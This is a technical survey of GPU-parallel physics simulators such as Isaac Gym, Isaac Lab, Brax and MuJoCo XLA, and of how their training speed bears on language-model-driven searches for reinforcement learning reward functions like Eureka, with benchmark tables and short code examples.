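# GPU-parallel physics simulators and the automated search for reward functions

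## What a reward search is and why every candidate costs a training run

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to control something, such as a robot arm or a set of traffic lights. The designer supplies a reward function, a piece of code that gives the learner a number at each step, and training adjusts the learner's behaviour to maximise the total. Good reward functions are hard to write, so an automated reward search uses a program, in recent work nearly always a large language model, to write many candidates. The search then trains a controller with each candidate in a separate run and keeps the candidates whose controllers do the task best.

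Many of these searches run on GPU-parallel simulators, which simulate thousands of copies of a robot at once on a single graphics processor. In *Eureka*, the best-known work of this kind, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained every candidate in Isaac Gym, Nvidia's GPU-parallel simulator, and put the gain in learning speed at up to a factor of 1,000. One could conclude from this gain that such simulators made reward search possible.

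### The reinforcement learning loop

A training run repeats one small cycle. The policy, which is the controller under training, receives an observation (for a robot arm, its joint angles and the position of the object in front of it) and returns an action, such as a set of motor commands. The simulator works out what happens next, and the reward function returns a number for the result. One action together with the simulator's response makes one environment step. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises the expected total reward

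$$J(\pi; R) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

where $s_t$ and $a_t$ are the state and the action at step $t$, and $\gamma$, a discount factor a little below one, makes early reward count for more than late reward. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on reusing parts of reward functions, describes $R$ as the only task-specific signal in this expression and concludes that it entirely determines the learned behaviour. That goes slightly too far, since the same reward function can perform very differently when the settings of the learning algorithm change, as Ma and colleagues note.

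Most reward searches train with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which alternates between collecting a batch of steps with the current policy and making several passes of gradient updates over that batch. The steps often come from many copies of the environment running at once. In *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) kept each update small by clipping the objective, which removes any gain from moving an action's probability more than about 20 percent from its old value. PPO then collects a new batch with the updated policy, so a run needs fresh environment steps throughout. The original tests on simple simulated robots used one million steps per run.

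### Sparse and shaped rewards

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), an Anthropic and University of Edinburgh benchmark study of reward search methods, uses the example of a robot arm that must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. A sparse reward for this task gives 1 at the step when the two-second hold is complete and 0 at every other step. This reward states the goal exactly, but the algorithm learns almost nothing from it, because an untrained arm moves more or less at random and practically never grasps the cube, lifts it and holds it there. Every attempt scores zero, so the algorithm has no basis for ranking one above another.

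A shaped reward pays for progress along the way. For the cube it might read

$$R = R_{\text{reach}} + R_{\text{lift}} + R_{\text{hold}}$$

where $R_{\text{reach}}$ grows as the gripper nears the cube, $R_{\text{lift}}$ grows with the cube's height, and $R_{\text{hold}}$ pays for every step at the target.

*Beyond Scripted Search* (Li, Tan and Wang, 2026) shows how much the reward function can matter when training policies for a pair of simulated robot hands. Across ten tasks, policies trained with only the success signal as reward succeeded in 1.4 percent of attempts on average. With the best reward functions from six automated searches, average success ranged from 64 to 92 percent under the same training settings. Each search had up to 128 candidates to pick from, which inflates these success rates somewhat, but hardly enough to explain the gap.

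Shaping can also go wrong. In one early experiment, an agent on a simulated bicycle received reward for driving towards its goal and no penalty for driving away from it, and it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced some well-known bugs of shaping to the form of the extra reward. They proposed assigning a potential to every state, such as one that rises near the goal, and using only the change in potential from each state to the next as the extra reward. A full circle then adds no net reward (ignoring discounting), and the best policy for the original task remains the best. The guarantee doesn't cover how quickly a learner finds that policy, and most people still design rewards by trial and error. In a survey that Ma and colleagues cite, 92 percent of reinforcement learning researchers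 and practitioners reported doing so, and 89 percent called their own results sub-optimal.

### The reward design problem

The number that a learner maximises and the number that its designer cares about need not be the same. Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto turned this observation into a formal problem in 2009, and Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, later set it out more fully. Papers on reward search usually write the problem as

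$$R^* = \arg\max_{R \in \mathcal{R}} F(A(R))$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of reward functions being searched. $A$ is the learning algorithm, together with its environment and training budget, and $A(R)$ is the policy it produces when it trains on $R$. $F$ is the task score, a fixed measure of how well that policy performs the task; some papers call it fitness. If the arm holds the cube for the required two seconds in eight attempts out of ten, $F$ is 0.8. Training involves chance, so strictly speaking the search should maximise the expected value of $F(A(R))$.

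The formula contains two searches, one nested in the other. The inner loop is the reinforcement learning run that searches for a good policy under a given $R$. The outer loop searches for a good $R$, and each inner run produces the score for one candidate.

Singh and colleagues ran both loops in a toy six-by-six grid world with two boxes that could hold food. The task score counted meals. Their outer loop tested 54,000 reward functions, nearly every combination in a coarse table of values, and simulated learning agents under each one for lifetimes of 10,000 or 20,000 steps. When food was available throughout, the highest-scoring reward function rewarded agents for eating and also rewarded hungry agents for having just opened a box. Agents that learned from it ate more than agents that learned from the best reward function based on food alone.

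Even with one short lifetime per candidate, that search comes to 540 million environment steps. It was feasible because a step in such a grid takes almost no computation, and because the candidates could depend only on hunger and the state of the boxes. Simulating a hand with contacts and friction takes much more computation per step.

### Why the score has no formula

When $R$ is a program, $F(A(R))$ has no formula or gradient (the direction in which a small change raises the value fastest), so it can't be maximised in the usual ways. Getting from the text of a reward function to its task score takes perhaps millions of environment steps and a long series of updates to a neural network, and each update changes the behaviour that produces the next batch of data. A larger weight on $R_{\text{reach}}$ may bring the gripper to the cube sooner, or it may leave the gripper hovering there permanently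 because hovering already earns a high reward.

A gradient also requires small changes, which only a program's numerical constants allow. A term for holding the cube, for example, is either in the program or not. Lehman, Jain and colleagues (2022) observe in *Evolution through Large Models* that edits to code are discrete and often change its function dramatically. Li and colleagues consider the usual substitutes for a gradient and find none suitable. Methods that estimate a direction by perturbing parameters can adjust the constants but not the program's structure. Evolution strategies, in the technical sense, adapt a probability distribution over a continuous space, which reward programs do not form. A statistical model that predicts scores from earlier candidates would need data from many full training runs before its predictions were useful.

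Gradients can be computed for more restricted kinds of reward function. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) computed the gradient of an agent's fitness with respect to its reward function, using a process similar to the backpropagation through time that trains recurrent neural networks. This approach needs a reward function with adjustable parameters and a learning process that can be differentiated. It does not apply when a language model adds, deletes and rewrites terms at will, or when the task score comes from people. In *REvolve* (2024), a reward search for autonomous driving, fitness is based on human judgments of the trained policies, so it is non-differentiable whatever form the reward takes.

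The reliable way to score a candidate is therefore to train a policy on it and measure the result. Li and colleagues estimate that one such evaluation takes hours for control tasks in robotics and in systems such as power grids, and that a full search takes hundreds of hours. They measure how much work a search takes by the number of candidates it evaluates, because policy training takes longer than any other step in the loop.

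### One round of a search

Most published methods repeat the same steps each round. A language model proposes a batch of candidate reward functions from a description of the task and, often, the environment's source code. Some methods then screen the batch for coding errors or run a proxy evaluation, which estimates quality with little compute, for example by checking whether a candidate ranks recorded successes above recorded failures. The inner loop trains a policy on each remaining candidate. The search then measures each policy's task score or, if it has no access to that score, uses a vision-language model to rate images of the policy in action. It selects the best candidate or the best few, and the language model revises them using the scores and training statistics.

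*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a round in which Eureka worked on a button-pressing task for a robot arm. The language model wrote eight reward functions, all of which passed the checks, and PPO trained a policy on each for one million environment steps. The best policy succeeded in 89 percent of attempts and the worst in none, but finding this out took eight million simulation steps. Eureka kept the best candidate and gave the model a record of how its components, such as the rewards for reaching and pressing, had changed during training. The model then wrote a revised version. In the study's standard set-up, a search runs for five rounds of eight candidates, for a total budget of 40.

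### Mutation by language model

Researchers call these searches evolutionary, by analogy with breeding. The candidates form a population. Selection keeps those with high task scores, mutation alters a copy of one candidate, and crossover combines parts of two. Eureka uses a reduced version that carries only the best candidate of each round forward, omits crossover, and restarts the whole search several times to avoid getting stuck. *REvolve* is closer to the standard method. According to *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, *REvolve* keeps several separate populations and adds a new candidate to one only if its fitness at least matches that population's average.

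Genetic programming, which evolves code, had already produced reward functions by 2010, but mutation was its weak point. The survey *Evolutionary Machine Learning and Games* (2023) points out that editing code character by character leads to a combinatorial explosion of possible changes. Lehman and colleagues replaced random edits with a language model trained on code changes from GitHub and the messages programmers wrote to describe them. Given a program and a message such as "Small change to make_walker function", the model produced a plausible edit.

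They tested the idea by planting up to five bugs in a short function and asking for a repair in a single mutation. The success rate of random mutation fell exponentially with the number of bugs, and it never fixed all five in 100,000 trials. The language model fixed all five, and general code-writing models with a suitable prompt did better still. Ma and colleagues took essentially this last approach with Eureka, which shows GPT-4 the best reward function from the previous round, with feedback, and asks for improved ones.

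A language model used as a mutation operator can stop producing new programs when there is no selection. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines repeated mutation without selection and gives an example in which the chain ends up alternating between two programs. Selection by task score does not entirely remove the problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports diminishing returns from later rounds, probably because they mostly tune the weights of existing terms. A good mutation operator can reduce the number of candidates a search needs, but each one still requires a training run.

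### The claim in testable form

For each task, Ma and colleagues ran five independent searches of five rounds, with 16 candidates per round, or 400 candidates in all. Li and colleagues allowed each method 72 or 128 candidates. Smaller searches can work without a GPU-parallel simulator, since the button-pressing round above ran PPO on a CPU. The claim to test is therefore that searches of the published size would not have been practical without GPU-parallel simulation, counting both machine time and wall-clock time (how long the researchers wait). A competing explanation for the timing of these searches is that language models able to write usable reward code had arrived only shortly before.

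Speed benchmarks measure throughput, the total number of environment steps per second across all parallel environments. They show how much faster a simulator has become, but not how much of a training run's time is spent on simulation. A more direct way to judge whether a search is affordable is essentially to multiply the number of candidates by the cost of one run. The result is only as accurate as the assumptions about hardware and training length.

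Experiments with reward searches can show how many candidates a search needs before its results stop improving. If 30 candidates do nearly as well as 400, a slow simulator is much less of an obstacle. Published work can show whether searches cluster in fields with fast simulators, but the same pattern would appear if robotics just had clearer task scores and more open code than other fields.

Case reports from domains without GPU-parallel simulators come closest to a direct test of the claim. A search of several hundred full training runs in such a domain, on a comparably hard task and at a price an ordinary research group could afford, would be strong evidence against it. Reports of searches cut short for lack of computing time would support it. Experiments on proxy evaluation would help show whether researchers without a fast simulator can avoid most of the training runs.

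## Speed benchmarks of Isaac Gym and Isaac Lab

In *Isaac Gym*, Makoviychuk, Wawrzyniak and colleagues (2021) reported that a simulated four-legged robot learned to run after 20 seconds of training on one graphics processor (GPU), and a humanoid after less than four minutes. Ma and colleagues built Eureka on this simulator two years later. Much of the argument that fast simulators made reward search practical rests on training times like these.

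### Physics on the CPU, learning on the GPU

A CPU has relatively few cores, each fast and able to run its own program. A GPU has thousands of simpler units that work best when they all apply the same operation to different data. Neural networks suit a GPU well, but MuJoCo, PyBullet and other common physics engines were written for CPUs. Most robotics researchers therefore split the training loop between the two processors.

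In a typical version of this arrangement, the policy network on the GPU computed an action for every environment, and the computer copied the actions into main memory. The CPU cores advanced the physics and computed each environment's observation and reward, which the computer then copied back to the GPU. This copying happened at every environment step, and a training run needs millions of steps. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, cite a finding that the transfer can take up to 50 times as long as the GPU's processing. Running the policy on the CPU as well avoids the copying at each step, but the whole batch of data still must be copied to the GPU for every update.

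The number of cores set a second limit. With one environment per thread, a 64-core processor can run about 128 environments at once, and that many threads compete for memory. Running more environments required a cluster. OpenAI used almost 30,000 CPU cores for several months to train a robot hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube.

When only the physics runs on the GPU, data still has to be copied between the GPU and the CPU at every step. Some of the Isaac Gym developers built such a system in 2018. After each physics step, it copied the simulation state to the CPU, computed observations and rewards there, and copied those back to the GPU for the policy. It then copied the policy's actions to the CPU and back to the GPU for the physics simulation.

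### Keeping the whole loop on the GPU

Isaac Gym removes these copies. Nvidia's physics engine, PhysX, computes the motion on the GPU and leaves the results in GPU memory as tensors, which are arrays of numbers. One tensor has a row for every robot or loose object, with 13 numbers for its position, orientation, velocity and rate of rotation. Another contains the position and velocity of every joint. PyTorch, the software library that runs the policy network, reads the same memory. The policy outputs another tensor, which PhysX uses as the next motor commands.

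All the environments sit in one large scene and advance together. The GPU runs the same kernels (small programs that it applies to many items at once) on every body and joint in every environment, and a filter stops robots in different environments from colliding. A high-end GPU is fully used only when it has many thousands of objects to process, so adding environments takes little extra time at first. On a CPU, once every core is in use, the time grows roughly in proportion to the number of environments.

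When some of the robots fall over, the program resets them by writing new starting positions into their rows of the same tensors, leaving the other rows unchanged. The shared scene makes the simulator less flexible, because all the robots stand on a single terrain surface that is hard to change during a run. Rudin and colleagues got around this by laying every type and difficulty of terrain side by side at the start. A robot that had mastered its patch of ground moved to a harder one at its next reset.

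### A reward function for thousands of robots at once

A reward function for Isaac Gym has to return one number per environment in a single call. The code below is shortened from the version Makoviychuk and colleagues used for the Shadow Hand, a five-fingered robot hand that has to turn a cube to a target orientation.

```python
def compute_reward(object_pos, target_pos, rot_error, actions):
    distance = torch.norm(object_pos - target_pos, dim=-1)
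    rotation = 1.0 / (rot_error.abs() + 0.1)
    effort = (actions ** 2).sum(dim=-1)
    return -10.0 * distance + rotation - 0.0002 * effort
```

With 16,384 simulated hands, `object_pos` has 16,384 rows of three coordinates, and `actions` has 16,384 rows of 20 motor commands. The second line measures how far each cube is from its target position. The third gives each hand a term that rises to 10 as the error in the cube's angle shrinks to zero. The fourth adds up the squared commands, and the last line subtracts a small penalty based on that sum. The function returns 16,384 rewards without a loop. The full version also adds a bonus of 250 when a cube reaches its target orientation. It does this with an operation that chooses a value separately for each row, which an ordinary `if` statement can't do. A language model that writes candidate reward functions for Isaac Gym has to use this style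 too.

Replacing the reward function doesn't change the physics, because the function runs after the physics step. It only reads tensors and returns another tensor, which goes to the learning algorithm. A search program can therefore insert a new candidate and start the next training run with the same robot, scene and physics kernels. If a candidate needs a quantity the environment doesn't provide, such as the force on a particular fingertip, someone has to extend the environment first.

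CPU simulators also let users change the reward function, but Isaac Gym runs a candidate function written in ordinary Python at GPU speed for all environments, without users having to write specialised GPU code. The 2018 system computed observations and rewards in optimised C++ code.

Isaac Lab, Nvidia's successor to Isaac Gym, makes the separation more explicit. Users can define a reward as a list of weighted terms and, according to *R²D²*, Nvidia's digest of its robotics research, swap this list without changing the robot's sensors. The software can also log how much each term contributed, the kind of record that Eureka passes to its language model. *Isaac Lab* (2025), Nvidia's paper on the framework, reports that environments written as a single script ran only 3.5 percent faster on average than environments in this modular form on one GPU.

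### Training times in 2021

For most of their benchmarks, Makoviychuk and colleagues used one Nvidia A100, a data-centre GPU, with an ordinary desktop CPU. They trained with PPO and averaged each result over five runs with different random seeds.

| Task | Parallel environments | Environment steps per second | Time to a trained policy | Steps in a full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, a simple four-legged robot | 4,096 | 540,000 | 20 seconds to run well, under 2 minutes to converge | 32 million |
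| Humanoid | 4,096 | about 200,000 | under 4 minutes to run well | 327 million |
| ANYmal, a four-legged industrial robot, on flat ground | 4,096 | not given | under 2 minutes | 65 million |
| Shadow Hand, turning a cube | 16,384 | up to 150,000 | 5 minutes to 10 successes in a row, under 35 minutes to 20 | 655 million |

(For ANYmal, the paper's list of training settings gives 8,192 environments instead of 4,096.)

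The shortest training times depend on the total reward chosen as the target. The ant reached 3,000, which counts as running well, in 20 seconds, but needed about 100 seconds to reach 7,000. The humanoid passed 5,000 in under four minutes and took about 17 minutes to reach 7,000.

A reward search can't use these reward thresholds to end training, because every candidate has its own scale of reward. Searches usually train each candidate for a fixed number of steps rather than until it reaches a certain task score, which a poor candidate might never do. At the throughput in the table, a full run takes about 27 minutes for the humanoid and 73 minutes for the Shadow Hand. These figures are better estimates of the training time per candidate than the headline times, although a search may well use shorter runs.

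### Comparison with CPU clusters

The Shadow Hand task came from OpenAI, which trained a policy for it in 2018 on eight GPUs and 384 machines with 16 CPU cores each. Makoviychuk and colleagues recreated the task with similar random variation in the physics and the same observations, limited to what sensors on a real hand could supply. Their policy reached 20 successes in a row in under an hour on a single A100 GPU. OpenAI's set-up needed 30 hours to do the same, or about 184,000 CPU core-hours plus the GPU time. With a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps, training in Isaac Gym took just under six hours on average to reach 37 successes in a row, compared with about 17 hours for OpenAI.

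The simulator accounts for only part of the difference. The A100 was a newer GPU than OpenAI's. The Isaac Gym version also used a different reward function and type of action, and it left out the delays and the slack in the motors that OpenAI had simulated. OpenAI published only one run, so chance may also have played a part. Still, none of these changes could plausibly make up for the 6,144 CPU cores that OpenAI used.

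Wall-clock time fell only about thirtyfold in one case and threefold in the other, well below the 100- to 1,000-fold speedup the paper gives for the training pipeline in general. OpenAI's cluster had already provided much of the speed. Isaac Gym's larger contribution here was to let researchers with one GPU run such experiments.

A second comparison is more relevant to a small research group. A humanoid simulated in Isaac Gym learned to imitate recorded human movements in about six minutes, over 39 million steps. An earlier implementation in PyBullet took 30 hours to simulate a similar number of steps on 16 CPU cores. Isaac Gym was therefore 300 times as fast, running roughly 108,000 steps per second compared with 360.

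Part of the gain came from keeping the data on the GPU. The humanoid learned to run in a quarter of the time it took in the group's 2018 system, which already simulated the physics on a GPU. Newer hardware must also account for some of that improvement.

### Walking on flat and rough ground

Rudin and colleagues used Isaac Gym to train walking policies for the physical ANYmal robot. On a single workstation GPU, training a policy for flat ground took under four minutes. Training a policy for slopes, stairs and scattered obstacles took under 20 minutes, with 4,096 simulated robots and about 147 million environment steps. In simulation, the second policy climbed stairs with 20-centimetre steps almost every time. It also worked on the physical robot, although the team limited the robot's speed because of errors in its terrain map.

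Earlier policies for rough ground had taken much longer to train. One that walked without sensing the terrain needed 12 hours, and three that did sense it needed between 82 and 120 hours. The comparison somewhat favours the new method, because the 120-hour policy coped better with faulty terrain maps, and Rudin and colleagues did not aim to produce the most robust controller possible.

Fast training also helped the team design rewards. The first policies often dragged a leg or held the body too high or too low, so the team adjusted the weights of the nine reward terms until the gait was suitable for the real robot. For Cassie, a two-legged robot, they had to add a reward for standing on one foot. Each change required another training run, which is far easier to accept at 20 minutes than at 120 hours. Rudin and colleagues listed automatic tuning among the possibilities opened up by training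 in minutes, two years before Eureka used this kind of speed to search for reward functions.

### PPO with thousands of environments

The size of the batch that PPO collects for each update is

$$B = n_{\text{robots}} \times n_{\text{steps}}$$

where $n_{\text{steps}}$ is the number of steps that each robot takes between updates. A batch that is too small gives noisy updates, and one that is too large wastes simulation time on repetitive data. More robots must therefore mean fewer steps for each of them. Rudin and colleagues settled on a batch of 98,304 steps, very large by the usual standards. With 128 robots, about as many as earlier CPU set-ups ran, each robot would contribute 768 steps, or some 15 seconds of simulated walking. With 4,096 robots each contributes 24 steps, which is less than half a second.

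Such short stretches make it harder to tell which actions were good. PPO usually judges an action by adding up the rewards of the steps that follow and estimating the rest with a critic, a second network that predicts future reward. With fewer real steps, the result depends more on the critic, whose predictions are poor early in training. For ANYmal, learning got worse when each robot took fewer than about 25 steps between updates, so the team's final setting of 24 is close to the limit. This limit varies by task, and the Shadow Hand learned to turn the cube with only eight steps per update.

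Time limits also need special care because a robot may reach one in the middle of a batch. ANYmal's training episodes last up to 20 seconds, which covers about 40 updates. When a robot runs out of time, all future reward appears to vanish, and the critic can't predict this. Rudin and colleagues fixed the problem by adding the critic's estimate of the missing reward whenever an episode hit the time limit, which raised total reward by 10 to 20 percent. They also used much larger mini-batches than usual for the gradient updates, which made learning more stable without slowing it.

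The researchers looked for the best number of robots by training policies with 128 to 16,384 robots at three batch sizes. They ran each setting five times, with 1,500 updates per run. Training time fell almost in proportion as the number of robots rose to about 4,000, and more slowly after that. Policy quality dropped sharply when there were too many robots, because each one then contributed too few consecutive steps to a batch. Larger batches allowed more robots before this drop but took longer to collect. Quality also declined a little with very few robots, probably because successive steps by the same robot are very similar. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 robots with a batch of roughly 100,000 or 200,000 steps.

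Makoviychuk and colleagues found similar limits. For the ant, going from 256 to 8,192 environments cut the time to reach a reward of 7,000 from about 1,000 seconds to 100, but doubling the number to 16,384 brought no further gain. The humanoid did best with 4,096 environments. Beyond that, training took longer and produced worse gaits, unless each environment also ran for more steps between updates. The Shadow Hand benefited from more environments than the ant or the humanoid did, and its training time fell from about 14 hours with 256 environments to about one hour with 16,384.

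Because of these limits, a larger GPU won't keep shortening the training run for a single candidate. A search can still use more hardware, because the candidates in each round are independent and can train in parallel. Memory is seldom an obstacle for robots without cameras. Training 4,096 ANYmals on rough ground took about six gigabytes, which fits on many consumer graphics cards.

### What Isaac Lab measures now

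The *Performance Benchmarks* page of Isaac Lab's documentation gives throughput for stepping the environments alone and for the full training loop. Comparing the two shows how much of the training time simulation takes. The figures below are for an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU.

| Task | Parallel environments | Steps per second, environment only | Steps per second, full training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balancing a pole on a cart | 4,096 | 1,100,000 | 510,000 |
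| Cartpole with a colour camera | 1,024 | 50,000 | 32,000 |
| G1 humanoid on rough ground | 4,096 | 94,000 | 82,000 |
| Shadow Hand, turning a cube | 8,192 | 200,000 | 170,000 |

For the cartpole, the policy and its updates now take more than half of the training time, so a faster simulator could at most roughly double the overall speed. For the humanoid and the hand, stepping the environments still takes about 85 percent of the time, so a faster simulator would help a good deal. People are also most likely to want an automated search for these harder tasks.

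The Shadow Hand's 170,000 steps per second is not much more than the 150,000 that Isaac Gym reached in 2021. The GPUs and software differ, so the comparison is inexact, but there is no sign of a second jump as large as the first. Nvidia reports similar speeds for other tasks: 135,000 steps per second for a walking H1 humanoid and over 150,000 for a robot arm opening a cabinet drawer.

In the *Isaac Lab* tests, throughput on tasks without cameras grew almost in proportion to the number of GPUs. With eight GPUs and 16,384 environments, throughput passed 1.6 million steps per second on the drawer task and 900,000 on a task in which a robot hand and arm grasp and lift an object. Both figures include the time spent on learning.

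Single-core CPU speed still limits parts of the physics engine and the main training loop. On the drawer task, a workstation with one consumer GPU and a fast eight-core CPU nearly matched a server with two professional GPUs and slower cores. The developers aim to remove these bottlenecks in later versions.

Nvidia's own tests don't establish how Isaac Lab compares with rival software. ManiSkill's *Performance Benchmarking* reports that ManiSkill, another GPU-parallel simulator, was faster than Isaac Lab in most settings and used much less GPU memory with realistic cameras. ManiSkill's developers, like Nvidia, have an interest in the result, and their comparison covers only the cartpole task.

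### Cameras and contacts

Adding a camera to the cartpole task cuts training throughput from 510,000 steps per second to 32,000, a factor of 16. Part of the drop comes from running only a quarter as many environments. One reason for running fewer is memory, since the version with a camera uses about 20 times as much GPU memory per environment, according to Isaac Lab's figures.

The rendering method greatly affects how many cameras a GPU can simulate and how fast it runs. In one test in *Isaac Lab*, a GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory ran out with more than 48 cameras when it rendered each view separately at the highest quality. Rendering all the views as tiles of one large image allowed several thousand cameras, with some loss of realism. A third method, which traces rays to measure distances and skips colour and lighting, was faster than tiled rendering at low resolutions but slower at high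 ones.

A reward search may be able to avoid much of the computation needed to render camera images. In a common method, researchers first train a teacher policy on the exact positions and velocities in the simulator, then train a second policy to imitate the teacher from camera images. A search could compare candidate reward functions using teachers alone, and train a camera-based policy only for the winner. This wouldn't suit tasks in which the robot has to learn to look around for what it needs, because the teacher gets the position of everything from the simulator and doesn't need to look.

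Contacts are harder to avoid, because tasks often depend on them. Rudin and colleagues found that detecting and resolving contacts took up much of the simulator's time. They kept collision shapes only for the robot's feet, shanks, knees and base, and they spread the robots out because the engine spent time detecting contacts between neighbours that it then ignored. In the first minutes of training, when the robots were crowded together and kept falling, simulation took about twice as long as it did at the end. A candidate reward function that leaves its robots on the ground could therefore take longer to test than a good one, even with the same number of steps.

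The number and type of joints also affect the speed. Digit, a two-legged robot whose leg linkages form closed loops, needs extra rounds of calculation at each physics step to keep the simulation stable.

Dexterous tasks can be slow to simulate and also need a great many simulation steps. In one example from *Isaac Lab*, a robot arm and hand move an object to a given position and orientation. Eight training runs, each on one or two GPUs, exchanged their best settings and policies as they trained. The group converged after about 16 hours, which is 128 to 256 GPU-hours for a single reward function. Some of that time went to tuning the learning algorithm, which a reward search could perhaps do once and reuse. But a search over hundreds of candidate reward functions would still take a great deal of GPU time on a task like this, even with a GPU-parallel simulator.

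Version 3.0 of Isaac Lab, which Nvidia announced in November 2026, may reduce the training time for such tasks. It lets users choose between PhysX and Newton, a newer open-source physics engine. Docca (2026) reports in *Practice Makes Precise*, an Nvidia blog post, that version 3.0 with Newton trained up to 2.5 times as fast as version 2.3 with PhysX on a dexterous task with camera input. The figure is Nvidia's own and comes from one benchmark. The release notes for the 3.0 beta also describe an experimental feature that bundles many small GPU operations into a single launch. This reduces the delay between operations, so it should help most on simple tasks, where the physics takes little time.

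## Speed benchmarks of Brax, MuJoCo XLA and MuJoCo Warp

Isaac Gym keeps physics and learning in the same GPU memory but uses separate software for each. PhysX moves the robots, then PyTorch trains the policy. Google researchers joined the two more closely. *Brax* (Freeman, Frey and colleagues, 2021) presents a physics engine written in JAX, a Python library for numerical computing, along with JAX versions of PPO and other learning algorithms. The XLA compiler can turn the physics, the reward function and the learning algorithm into a single program for a GPU or for a TPU, Google's machine-learning chip.

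Google DeepMind later brought the developers of Brax and MuJoCo into one team. The company's release announcement, *MuJoCo 3*, introduced the team's MuJoCo XLA (MJX), a JAX version of the MuJoCo physics engine.

### Physics and learning in one program

A JAX programmer writes the code for one robot and lets the library extend it to thousands.

```python
def step(state, action):
    new_state = physics_step(state, action)
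    return new_state, reward(new_state, action)

step_all = jax.jit(jax.vmap(step))
```

Here `jax.vmap` turns the function for one robot into a function for a batch, and `jax.jit` marks the result for compilation at the first call to `step_all`. During that call, JAX runs the Python code once with placeholders instead of numbers and records every operation. XLA then merges operations where it can and produces machine code for the chip. Later calls with arrays of the same size run that machine code and skip the Python.

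Training scripts often compile the entire inner loop in this way. *LocoMuJoCo* (Al-Hafez, Tateo and colleagues, 2026), a library for teaching simulated bodies to imitate recorded movements, puts the environment steps and gradient updates into one compiled loop, so no Python code runs between steps. The data stays on the chip throughout, as it does in Isaac Gym. The same code can also run on TPUs and across many connected chips.

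Because a whole training run is now one function, `jax.vmap` can also batch several runs, for example with different random seeds or different weights on the same reward terms. This helps when a single run leaves part of the chip idle, but a run with 8,192 robots may leave little of it idle. Candidate reward functions with different code are harder to batch, because every run in the batch has to perform the same operations. A search could still batch them by compiling 16 candidates into one program, computing all 16 rewards at every step and letting each run use its own. This would usually add little work, because a reward function takes much less computation than the physics.

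### Contacts and fixed array sizes

XLA needs a fixed size for every array when it compiles a program. The number of contacts in a simulation changes, since a walking robot touches the ground with one or two feet and a fallen one may touch it in ten places. MuJoCo XLA (MJX) therefore reserves space for the contacts that could occur and computes all of them at every step.

Al-Hafez and colleagues measured how much checking every collision pair slows MJX, using a model of the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. The model had 34 collision shapes, which gave 502 pairs that could touch, and MJX checked all of them at every step. When the researchers allowed only the 14 pairs between the feet and the floor, MJX ran 5 to 9 times as fast. The same change altered the speed of ordinary MuJoCo on a CPU by less than 5 percent.

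Adding bodies to a scene has a similar effect. MuJoCo's documentation reports that MJX loses speed faster than the CPU version as the number of humanoids rises from one to ten. It also warns that collisions between detailed meshes are slow, which affects tasks such as assembling machine parts.

Users can make MJX faster by simplifying the physics. *MuJoCo Playground* (Zakka, Tabanpour and colleagues, 2025), a collection of robot tasks for MJX, lets only the feet collide in its main walking tasks. It also caps the number of contacts and cuts the solver's iterations in several simpler tasks. These shortcuts carry some risk for an automated reward search. If only the feet can collide, a policy can learn to swing one leg through the other, and a task score measured in the same simulator may not reveal it. A person watching the robot would notice, but an automated search may keep the reward function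 that produced this gait.

### Recompiling for every candidate

A new reward function normally requires recompiling the whole loop, even though the physics has not changed, because the reward code is part of the compiled program. JAX has to trace the code again, and XLA has to produce new machine code. A candidate that differs from an earlier one only in its weights can reuse the old machine code if the program takes those weights as inputs. But language models often add and rewrite terms, so most candidates would need their own compilation.

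Zakka and colleagues give a compilation time of one to three minutes for Playground's tasks. A full PPO run for the Go1, a four-legged robot, has 200 million steps and takes about eight minutes at the speed they report for one A100. Compilation would bring the total to nine to eleven minutes. Training a policy to balance a pole on a cart takes under a minute and a half, so compilation could easily take longer than training. Compiling 400 candidate reward functions one after another would take between 7 and 20 hours.

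A search could avoid most of this by compiling the reward function separately from the physics, but it would then lose the single loop and some of its speed. Isaac Gym doesn't have the problem, because its candidates are ordinary PyTorch code that runs after a physics step. One small advantage of JAX is that tracing a candidate exposes missing variables and arrays of the wrong shape before XLA starts the slow part of the compilation, so a search can discard such candidates with very little computation.

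### Training times with Brax and MuJoCo Playground

Brax simulated an ant at millions of steps per second on a single accelerator, and it trained policies for walking and simple manipulation in seconds to minutes. Google Research's *Speeding Up Reinforcement Learning with a New Physics Simulation Engine* described this performance on one TPU or GPU as equivalent to that of a large compute cluster. These figures come from Brax's developers, Freeman and colleagues, and were measured on simple bodies. The developers also rebuilt the standard test tasks in their own engine, so the ant task in Brax differs slightly from the one in MuJoCo.

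In Playground, Zakka and colleagues used one A100 to measure PPO throughput, including policy updates, for more realistic robots. They used two RTX 4090s to train most of the policies that they deployed on physical robots.

| Task | PPO steps per second on one A100 | Training time on two RTX 4090s |
|---|---|---|
| Go1, walking on flat ground | 417,000 | under 5 minutes |
| Berkeley Humanoid, walking on flat ground | 120,000 | under 15 minutes |
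| Unitree G1, walking on flat ground | 106,000 | under 30 minutes |
| LEAP hand, turning a cube | 76,000 | under 30 minutes |

The times for the walking robots cover the first stage of training, before fine-tuning on rough ground. Rough ground cut throughput for the Berkeley Humanoid from 120,000 steps per second to 30,000. A robot arm learned to pick up a small cube from camera images in ten minutes on one RTX 4090, and then succeeded in all 12 trials on the physical arm. The LEAP hand was less reliable, completing a median of 3.5 rotations before it failed in ten trials on the physical hand.

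These speeds are of the same order as Isaac Gym's. Isaac Gym simulated the Shadow Hand at up to 150,000 steps per second on the same type of GPU, roughly twice the speed of the LEAP hand in Playground, although the hands and settings differ. The JAX-based simulators gave researchers an open-source alternative with similar training times, but not another large increase in speed.

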